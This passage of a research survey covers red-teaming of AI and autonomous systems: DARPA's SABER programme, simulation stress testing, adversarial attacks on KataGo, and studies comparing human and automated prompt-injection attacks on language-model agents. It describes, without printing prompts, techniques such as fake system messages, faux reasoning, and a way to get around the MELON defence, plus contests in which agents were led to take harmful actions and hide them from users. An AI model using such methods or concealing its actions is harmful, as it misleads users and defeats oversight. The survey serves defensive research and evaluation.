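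The slides also label the drone exercise's measure under attack "mission failure rate", which conflicts with the solicitation's definition of *P*. Suppose a drone completes 90% of its missions undisturbed and 45% under attack. Under the solicitation's definition, *P* is 45/90, or 0.5. Using the failure rate under attack instead would give 55/90, or 0.61. If a stronger attack reduced the success rate to 9%, the solicitation's *P* would fall to 0.1, but the ratio using the failure rate would rise to 91/90, or 1.01, and the red team would lose points for a better attack. The label is probably a mistake, because Bastian defines the measure elsewhere on the same slide as the system's performance under attack.

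### What SABER would automate

Bastian calls an automated agent SABER's "desired end state". Given information about a system's pipeline, the agent would recommend techniques and tools to the red team. The results of each experiment would help improve later attacks. People would still have to take a printed pattern into a field or set up a transmitter.

The programme starts with much less automation. Specialist contractors develop the individual techniques, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. DARPA wants the toolkit to account for terrain and delivery method when it generates an attack, and to use new information about the target as the team acquires it. The government team leads the work on how to carry out the attacks.

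Dreadnode's agent can try hundreds of attacks on a chatbot in an afternoon and see which work. An agent for SABER would have only eight weeks of field experiments to learn from, and every attempt would need a vehicle, a crew and suitable weather. Bastian contrasts the agent's recommendations with choosing techniques at random. Comparing them with the choices of experienced red teamers would be a harder test, as it would be for Dreadnode's agent.

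SABER also depends on the laboratory research that DARPA criticises. Its contractors adapt known attacks for use outdoors, and the baseline experiments use existing tools. A red team with a week in the field has no time to try attacks that fail on a computer. The programme is a reason to use field tests to decide which laboratory findings matter, but not to abandon laboratory tests.

### Contracts and the wait for results

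DARPA told bidders to expect a start in November 2025, but the first known contracts began three months later. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) lists a contract with BAE Systems worth up to $3,888,370 and records 51 bids. The contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) gives the same start date for a $4,699,075 award to Lockheed Martin.

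In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. The company is developing physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company, which has experience with autonomous systems. The three awards total about $12.6 million, excluding any spending on the government team or the vehicles. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that more contracts were possible.

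If February 2026 was the programme's first month, the original schedule would put the ground exercise between June 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise between March and November 2027. On that schedule, the first three ground experiments would have taken place by the end of November 2026, but DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December.

The public may never see the full results, because DARPA must approve any publication and requires participants in the exercises to have at least a secret-level security clearance. The secrecy is understandable, since an enemy could learn from a detailed report how to stop the vehicles. It also means that outsiders may have to judge the case for field testing without its best evidence. SABER offers a good argument that laboratory results could mislead, but there is not yet a public measurement of how much they do.

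SABER does not fund work to make the vehicles harder to attack, but its red team will share what it learns with the teams that supply them.

### Other military trials

Allied researchers had attacked autonomous vehicles in the field before SABER began. In the TORVICE trial, Australian scientists used electronic warfare, lasers and interference with positioning systems to attack British and American robotic vehicles as they carried out missions (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). The vehicles were unarmed and stood in for mobile launchers and other ground vehicles. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, says the vehicles completed many missions, such as scouting a route. Most of these attacks would count as electronic warfare under SABER, so TORVICE covered some of the electronic, physical, cyber and adversarial AI techniques that DARPA now wants to combine.

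Testers can attack a system before its operational test. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods for developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still working on the system. Vulnerabilities found at that stage are cheaper to fix, and the later field test can concentrate on what remains.

A realistic exercise may not test the AI's security. ASDNews' *Overland AI Completes Successful Deployment with 3rd Brigade 82nd Airborne Division* (2026) reports a company's claim that four of its autonomous vehicles cut a US Army brigade's resupply times by about half. Soldiers playing the enemy were active during the exercise, and one delivery covered eight kilometres to a sniper team. Resupply time is a good measure of mission performance, but an opponent who hunts for a vehicle may not try to deceive its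 model. Still, the claim gives a sense of how much an attack could undo. If driving took up most of the delivery time, an attack that halved the vehicles' speed would cancel most of the benefit.

The US Army has also used generative AI in exercises, which SABER leaves out. CBS News (2026) reported from African Lion, a multinational exercise in Morocco, where an officer said a three-minute decision might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. Staff used Maven, a system from Palantir that combines battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. According to military and industry sources, its operators query that data through Claude, Anthropic's language model. Speed would be a poor measure for testing attacks on such a system, because an attacker who planted false information might make the decision worse without slowing it.

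## Searching simulations for mission failures

A red team may manage a few dozen drone flights in a week in the field, but a simulator can run thousands of missions overnight. A program can search these missions for failures the way attack algorithms search prompts and images. It changes parts of the scenario, such as the wind or another vehicle's path, runs the whole system, and receives a reward when the mission fails. It would therefore gain nothing by fooling the forest agency's truck detector if the heat camera still found the truck.

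The usual reason for automating the search is that scripted scenarios and physical trials may miss rare but critical failures that need a precise combination of inputs. Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026) make this argument about ground vehicles in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for finding the most likely way for a system to fail. The method needs a simulator that contains the system under test and a model of its surroundings. The simulator advances in small steps, and at each step a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another vehicle, can affect the system. A probability model, based on data or expert judgement, gives the likelihood of each disturbance. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances, whereas an ordinary simulation draws them at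 random.

The program looks for likely failures because unlikely ones are too easy to find. An oncoming car can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, and the resulting crash says little about the self-driving car. If *xₜ* is the disturbance at step *t* and *sₜ* is the state of the simulation, the program tries to

maximise log *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) + log *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) + … + log *p*(*xₙ* | *sₙ*), provided that the run ends in failure.

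Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the probabilities. The reward has two parts:

- At each step, the program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. This is a small penalty for a common disturbance and a large one for a rare disturbance.
- At the end of the run, it receives a fixed bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it loses points according to how far the system was from failing, which Lee and colleagues call the miss distance.

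Suppose a survey drone is three minutes from home and would land with 15% of its battery left if the air stayed calm. Each minute is calm with probability 0.7, has a headwind with probability 0.25, or has a gale with probability 0.05. A minute of headwind uses an extra 5% of the battery, and a minute of gale uses an extra 10%. The drone crashes if the wind uses up that 15%. The failure bonus is 20 points, and the miss distance is the percentage of battery left.

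| Wind in each minute | Probability | Battery left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm, calm | 34.3% | 15% | −1.1 − 15 = −16.1 |
| Headwind, headwind, calm | 4.4% | 5% | −3.1 − 5 = −8.1 |
| Gale, gale, gale | 0.01% | None, crashes | 20 − 9.0 = 11.0 |
| Gale, headwind, calm | 0.9% | None, crashes | 20 − 4.7 = 15.3 |
| Headwind, headwind, headwind | 1.6% | None, crashes | 20 − 4.2 = 15.8 |

The near miss in the second row scores better than a calm flight, which guides the program toward a crash. After it finds a crash, it can raise its reward only by finding a more likely one, and three minutes of headwind earns the highest reward.

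The search returns the single most likely failure sequence, which here is steady headwind. This result is easy to misread as the most common kind of failure or as a failure rate. A gale, a headwind and a calm minute can come in six different orders, which together have a probability of 5.3%, more than three times that of steady headwind. The drone's total chance of crashing is about 8.5%.

Many simulators do not let an outside program set the wind directly, so Lee and colleagues' program chooses the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. Because a given seed always produces the same disturbance, the program can find which sequences of seeds lead towards failure without access to the simulator's internals. It builds a tree of sequences, using most of its runs on promising branches and some on branches it has rarely tried. An engineer can watch the failure again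 by replaying the sequence that caused it.

### Near collisions in simulated airspace

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow.

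The search found 18 near collisions in 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated runs for each encounter. It found 25 in 100 encounters between three aircraft. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

These numbers measure how well the search worked, not how dangerous ACAS X was, because the researchers had chosen starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble. In a separate set of about six million random encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision about once in 5,700 encounters, roughly 20% less often than TCAS.

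The most useful discovery involved three aircraft that all received conflicting messages from one another. ACAS X instructed all three to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. Under the simulator's probability model, this was billions of times more likely than another case, in which one aircraft was trapped between two others. The developers already knew about the flaw and were working on it.

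Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the program when one system failed and the other did not. Searches from 2,700 starting positions found 10 from which ACAS X could have a near collision that TCAS avoided, and 22 with the opposite result. ACAS X warns pilots later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A developer could use the same comparison to check whether a software update made any missions worse, even if it improved the average.

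The simulator left out several things that matter in a real cockpit. Its sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures that noise would cause. Its pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay of three or five seconds. It also left out the early traffic alerts that ACAS X gives, so the researchers think some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found are even rarer than the model predicts. In one near collision, they could not tell whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

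A search is more exposed to such errors than random testing, because it keeps whatever produces a failure, including a mistake in the simulator. A search that finds no failure is also weak evidence of safety. Lee and colleagues note that when the program found no near collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed it. Mathematical verification can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible, but a system this complex usually has to be simplified first.

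### Scenarios on the edge of failure

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) presents the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built RAPT to help testers choose which live tests to run when they can run only a few. The tool searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result.

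In one example, a simulated undersea vehicle has to reach a goal about two kilometres away and return to a recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, can be anywhere in between, so six numbers describe a scenario. The vehicle gets one score for reaching the goal and another for returning safely. If it succeeds with an obstacle in one place and fails when the obstacle is a few metres further north, the two scenarios lie on either side of a boundary.

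RAPT finds boundaries in four steps:

1. It simulates an initial set of scenarios and scores each mission.
2. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried scenario, along with the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. It simulates more scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply or the uncertainty is high, then updates the model and repeats.
4. It groups the results by outcome and picks out pairs of similar scenarios with different outcomes.

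The uncertainty in step 3 stops the program from spending all its runs on the first boundary it finds. On mathematical test functions with known boundaries, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half as many samples as a standard method that spreads samples evenly. Each extra variable still greatly increases the number of runs needed.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely crash, so a drone designer who uses it needs a probability for the wind. RAPT doesn't need one. Its pairs show how much headwind the drone can take, but a boundary it finds may lie in conditions that the drone will never meet.

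### From the simulator to open water

In November 2017, the RAPT team took its simulated scenarios to the US Navy's test range at Keyport. In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) describes the trial as the first to use this kind of search to design field tests. The vehicle, a submersible about 1.5 metres long, had to visit several areas, surface at the right place and time to transmit data, and return to a recovery point without entering forbidden zones.

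The team had about 120,000 simulated missions to choose from but time for at most 24 runs on the water. It selected five pairs of scenarios, with the two scenarios in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary. It also simulated 2,000 slight variations of each selected scenario to see what other outcomes were possible.

Two errors in the simulation soon became clear. The tidal data bore almost no relation to the actual currents, and the vehicle's speed did not match the simulated speed. (Mullins writes in one place that the vehicle was faster than in the simulation and in another that it was slower.)

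| Change in behaviour the pair tested | Result on the water |
|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden zone near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Abandoning a waypoint | The expected change appeared, but the rest of the route differed |
| Ending the mission early to transmit | Both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team adjusted them |
| Going back to finish the mission | The same, and after the adjustment the vehicle still returned earlier than predicted |
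| Transmitting before finishing other tasks | Matched the simulation, with one run of each scenario because of bad weather |

Mullins counts the trial as a success because all the behaviours the team wanted to test appeared on the water, and the extra simulations had predicted the variations. The result is encouraging, but the test favoured the simulator. The team had picked boundaries partly because they seemed easy to reproduce, and had also supplied the software that steered the vehicle. The vehicle had no sonar, so it detected the forbidden zones with a simulated sensor even in the water.

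The trial also exposed a problem with searching for boundaries. In the most informative scenarios, a small change alters the outcome, so a small error in the simulator is also most likely to make the predicted outcome wrong. Testers can allow for this by running scenarios at several distances from the predicted boundary. They could then use measurements from live exercises, such as SABER's, to correct the simulator before the next search.

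Mullins writes that the Navy range would use RAPT to design further tests. UST Media lists RAPT among the tools already used to find the conditions in which an autonomous system operates safely.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

A simulator can reproduce a board game exactly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They rewarded this program for winning, so no one had to work out whether an error by KataGo would affect the outcome.

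The attacker had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's neural network on any board position but could not see the network's weights. It started with no knowledge of Go and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones. The researchers trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The main attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateur players, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing well.

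KataGo can look ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in "visits" to possible future positions. More search helped against the attack, but even an impractical amount did not stop it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096, already stronger than the best human players | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million, over an hour per move on a good home computer | 72% |

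People could copy the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players used the method against several other leading programs. The attacking program did much worse against unfamiliar opponents, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The expert evidently understood the weakness in a way that let him adapt.

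Limiting access to an AI system gives less protection when people can reuse a known attack without that access. The attacker needed many games against copies of KataGo to discover the weakness, but the people who used it afterwards needed only an explanation. The same could happen if a program found a manoeuvre that confuses a military vehicle and a soldier could learn it from a video.

### How defended versions fared

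KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could hardly win a game against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the vulnerability.

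| Defended program | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (a different attacker) | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker in the fourth row took less than 5% of the defender's computing power to create, but it became almost useless when the defender searched further ahead. The last attacker from the nine training rounds still won 42% of its games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the same ring, which amateurs easily learn to avoid.

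Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They suggest that a defender might become fully robust if it could train on enough different attacks, and that more efficient ways of finding them would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possibility, MADRID, which searches for varied game situations that cause a program to fail, without having to train an opponent.

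The results are a warning to anyone who trains a defence against their own attacker, as Wallace and colleagues did with language models. After finishing the defence, developers should train a new attacker against it and report that attacker's win rate.

### Bad luck and deliberate attacks

An adversary can cause failures that would almost never happen by chance. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (2022), a paper from the MITRE Corporation, makes this distinction for self-driving cars, whose object detectors can fail because of rare natural events or deliberate actions. Adaptive stress testing heavily penalizes improbable events. Timber thieves can order a truck-sized sheet printed with exactly the pattern needed to make a detector fail, but the search would ignore it because such a sheet has almost no chance of appearing in a forest by accident.

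An adversary can also take advantage of natural conditions. The thieves could use a weather forecast to choose a windy day. Suppose that on such a day each minute has a 70% chance of headwind and a 15% chance of gale. The survey drone's risk of crashing then rises from 8.5% to about 72%, so a risk estimate based on average weather would be far too low.

A search for attacks should therefore treat the adversary's choices differently from chance. The tester can list the actions available to the adversary, penalize each one for the money, time or access it requires, and assign probabilities only to what the adversary cannot control. The attack on KataGo roughly followed this plan. The attacker could make any legal move, however strange, and the researchers reported how much computing power the attack needed. Listing the possible actions is harder in a field test because no rulebook limits what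 an enemy may do.

### Deciding what counts as failure

Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, using a trick that most players would not accept. It got KataGo to end the game while a few of the attacker's stones were still scattered in KataGo's territory. Two people would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, but under the computer rules KataGo got no points for that territory. The researchers changed KataGo so that it could no longer end a game too early, and the trick stopped working completely. They then trained the attacker that captures rings.

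The attacker had done exactly what it was rewarded for. A drone test could go wrong in the same way. If the score counts every late return as a failure, the program may report hundreds of harmless delays before it finds a crash.

A single score can also hide a failure. At Keyport, 93% of the simulated missions achieved their main objectives, but 57% broke a safety rule, for example by entering a forbidden zone. A search that rewarded only missed objectives would have ignored most of these problems. The aircraft warning system ACAS X could prevent more near collisions by warning pilots earlier, but this would also cause more unnecessary alerts. A search that counted only collisions would always favour the earlier warning.

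Some missions have no clear rule to score against. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea are vague enough that Johns Hopkins APL is developing separate tools to measure how well uncrewed vessels follow them. Sailors and engineers have to agree on that measure before automated tests can search for violations.

### Recent work on driving and web agents

Driving researchers have used these searches for years. *AdvSim* (2021) reports that scenarios found by search caused collisions 32.8% of the time on average, more than three times the rate in the original scenarios. These scenarios were usually most effective against the driving system used to find them. A fixed library of difficult scenarios will therefore tend to make a new system look safer than a fresh search would.

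Newer methods let the other traffic react during the run. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a model that can plan a car's route also steers one hostile car. The hostile car and the planner under test react to each other, so dangerous situations develop without a collision script. The tester still chooses which car is hostile. The simulated pedestrians only replay recorded movements, so they cannot dodge a car or create a new hazard by trying to.

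Language models can now serve as both the attacker and the simulator. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) tests prompt injection against web agents that carry out tasks on simulated websites. One agent completed 75% of its tasks without an attack and 48% against trained attackers. It completed 23% when the attacker was Kimi K3, a much more capable model, even though Kimi K3 could plant only one instruction per task. Training the agent to resist attacks raised this to 31%.

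One set of attackers thus reduced the untrained agent's mission performance by about 27 points, and another reduced it by 52. Even the larger loss may be an underestimate, because the simulated websites displayed the planted instruction in only 72% to 81% of runs.

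## Do machines find what experts miss?

Programs can find failures in chatbots, image classifiers, board games and simulated missions. Success rates alone do not show whether skilled people would have missed those failures, so a tester has to compare what each side found. Suppose experts break 20 of 30 systems and a program breaks 25. The program's 25 may include all 20 that the experts broke, in which case the experts added nothing. But if only 15 systems were broken by both, the program broke ten that the experts missed, and the experts broke five that the program missed.

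Several studies have used both people and programs to test the same targets. The results differ on which does better, and few of the studies report how much the two sets of findings overlapped.

### Three meanings of "new"

A finding can be new in three ways, which the shop assistant with the secret discount code can illustrate:

- A new wording: one tester got the code by asking for an example code, and another gets it by asking for a sample voucher.
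- A new route to a known weakness: the owner knows that the assistant obeys people who have no right to give it orders, and a tester finds that it also obeys orders hidden in a product review.
- A new class of weakness: a tester discovers that the assistant keeps notes on each conversation and sometimes repeats one customer's notes to another. Nobody had thought of testing the notes.

What the owner has to do next roughly distinguishes a new wording of an attack from a new route or a new class. A good fix for the old wording should also stop the new one. A new route may need its own filter or training examples, and a new class must be added to the list of things to test. People will disagree about borderline cases, but a report of 5,000 successful attacks is of little use if it doesn't say how many were only new wordings.

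### Puzzles with a hidden flag

Some of the strongest evidence for automated testing comes from Crucible, a free site where Dreadnode hosts AI security puzzles. Most hide a string, called a flag, that a tester must obtain to solve the puzzle. The site checks the flag automatically, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 language-model puzzles over 400 days. Users who automated some or all of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

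The comparison did not control for effort. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8. The researchers also defined the groups partly by effort, labelling any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual. They used a classifier and language models to sort the rest.

The automated group also included people who worked both ways. If someone ran a script for an hour, gave up and then solved the puzzle by hand, the solve counted as automated. This mixed group had a success rate of 63.1%, and the purely automated group 76.9%. Users also chose their own method. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to write a script for a puzzle they can solve in minutes, so scripts tend to be used on harder puzzles. But users who can write a script may also be better attackers to begin with. The first bias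 would lower the success rate of automation and the second would raise it, and the data cannot separate them.

Automation made success more likely, but it rarely solved a puzzle that nobody had solved by hand. Users with automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles. But people working only by hand solved 28 of the puzzles between them, and users with automation solved 29. Two puzzles were solved only with automation and one only by hand. (The paper also gives a manual solving time for one of the two solved only with automation, so the count may be off by one.)

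In one puzzle, a chatbot guarded a table in a database. An automated session tried hundreds of variations on a request for the table's contents, and the 614th worked, apparently because it misspelled the table's name. A person solved another puzzle on the 12th attempt by turning the request into a guessing game, which was closer to a new method than the automated session's change of wording. Both attacks exploited the familiar weakness that a model can be persuaded to reveal a secret.

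*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 70 Crucible puzzles. Each agent received the same description and starter code as a human user, and could write and run its own programs. It had ten runs at each puzzle, with up to 100 steps per run. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 puzzles at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. Leading models did best at prompt injection, with an average success rate of 49%. No model reached 26% on puzzles that involved breaking into the surrounding software or working out what data a model had learned from. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current agents would probably solve more.

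AIRTBench also reports that agents were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on hard puzzles, finishing in minutes what took people hours or days. That ratio depends on how the researchers timed the people. The earlier Crucible study measured from a user's first attempt to the solution, including any breaks. If AIRTBench did the same, a night's sleep would count as time spent on the puzzle. The agents also had internet access, and nearly all the puzzles were public, so a stricter test would check that no agent had found a published solution.

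Dreadnode, which sells automated testing, produced both studies. The automatic flag check makes it hard to inflate the number of solved puzzles, but the choice of puzzles still matters. Someone designed each puzzle around a known weakness and hid a flag behind it, so a solved puzzle can show a new wording or route, but it is poor evidence that a program can discover a class of weakness nobody had thought of.

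### The same defences against people and a program

The best-known result in favour of people comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

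The researchers had results from both a program and a public contest for 29 combinations of a task, a model and usually a defence. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle email, calendars and messages.

| | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Entrants in a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes | A search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising attempts |
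| Effort | Each entrant decided how long to spend on each scenario | One run per scenario, with up to 800 queries |
| Judge | AgentDojo's automatic check, with human judges for appeals | The same automatic check |
| Scenarios broken | 100% by all entrants together, 75% by the best individual | 69% |

A scenario counted toward the 100% if any entrant broke it, which gives a crowd a large advantage. If 300 people each had a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would succeed. The program had a single run in this comparison. Its results varied a great deal between runs, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have helped it significantly.

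The program did fairly well against individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One beat the program by about two scenarios, and the program beat the other two people. The study is good evidence that a large crowd can beat one run of a program, but weak evidence that an expert can.

People broke every scenario. They found every vulnerable combination that the program found, plus nine that it missed.

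The program's attacks used encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and fake system messages. The researchers did not notice any completely new strategy, but the program did find a new way around one defence, MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as the result of planted text. The program succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. After the researchers gave it the details, it wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

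An older study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), also found that people did better. Expert red teamers succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks against four defences. They could spread a request over a conversation, which few automated attacks could then do. Their 537 published jailbreak conversations average about five prompts each. The experts had found a new method that the defences' designers had mostly not tested against. Programs can now use it too, through attacks such as Crescendo, so the study is weak evidence of how people compare with current tools.

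### What large contests add

Public contests collect far more human attacks than a company's red team could produce. Two of them tested AI agents on a platform run by the AI security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran for a month in spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the challenge's successor, which CAISI also described.

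| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 22 models in 44 scenarios | 13 models in 41 scenarios |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Judge | An AI system, with human experts for appeals | Usually a program that checked the agent's action and a language model that checked its final reply |
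| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

The second contest set a harder goal. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack, which a real attacker rarely could, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

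The totals from the two contests, 62,000 and 8,648, count attacks and may include several that exploit the same weakness. The researchers behind the first contest grouped attacks with very similar text and found templates that worked on many unrelated goals. One template worked on 58% of the goals against one Gemini model when only the harmful request was changed. The organisers of the second contest removed only exact copies, so two attacks that differed by a comma counted separately. Some strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios.

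Successes in the second contest rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and did not level off. The models may have had an almost unlimited number of weaknesses, but people reusing a few templates would produce the same pattern.

Prizes influence what people look for. The first Gray Swan contest paid partly for the number of successes, which rewarded reusing a template. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so entrants had a reason to reword attacks that already worked. Organizers who wanted new classes of weakness would have to pay for those, and someone would have to decide which entries qualified.

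The basic idea behind GPT-Red's fake chain of thought was not new, despite OpenAI's claim that the attack was. The report on the first contest lists a similar attack, "faux reasoning", among the common strategies. People were therefore using it by early April 2025, several months before the contest entry that resembled GPT-Red's. GPT-Red may have found a stronger version or a new place to plant it.

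These contests did not include a program working under the same conditions, so they cannot show what machines would have missed. Their results also depend on who enters. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

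Gray Swan relaunched the platform in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest on prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, though Reflection is not neutral, since it sponsored the contest. According to Kahn, the rules require a person to operate each agent being tested. This precaution is sensible, but it probably rules out fully automated entrants, so the contest is unlikely to settle how people compare with machines.

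### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Programs repeat themselves too, and *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that this repetition can weaken a defence. The study compared two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Both attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 385 tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 187 and collected 4,282.

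The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's. They tested both on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither copy had seen in training. Two were searches that could make about 250 attempts at each task. PISmith's collection of attacks was larger, but it produced the weaker defence. In the worst of the three attacks, the copy trained on it was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

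He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method, in which the model learns to copy what it did when there was no attack. They also tested their own attack program, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's | After PIPETTE-Red's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
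| Qwen, copying | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama, copying | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four cases. Only the first gap, at 20 points, is large, and the others are one or two tasks. Even the 20-point gap is uncertain. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 41 points.

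The result compares two trained models and does not show that training made either worse than the original. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen model. The study also does not show that large collections of attacks are harmful, since PIPETTE-Red collected the most, 8,299 on Qwen, and produced the best defence in every case.

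He and colleagues think the difference lies in how many techniques a collection covers. PISmith and RL-Hammer tend to reuse a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on the text rather than on how the attack works. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

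PIPETTE-Red uses a different measure. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, and the program reduces these descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques. When a new attack arrives, a language model grades how fully the listed techniques explain it. The attacker earns an extra reward of

*S* × (1 − *E*),

where *S* is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *E* runs from 0 for an unexplained attack to 1 for a fully explained one. A reworded copy has an *E* close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The program regularly updates the list, so a technique that was new last week stops paying.

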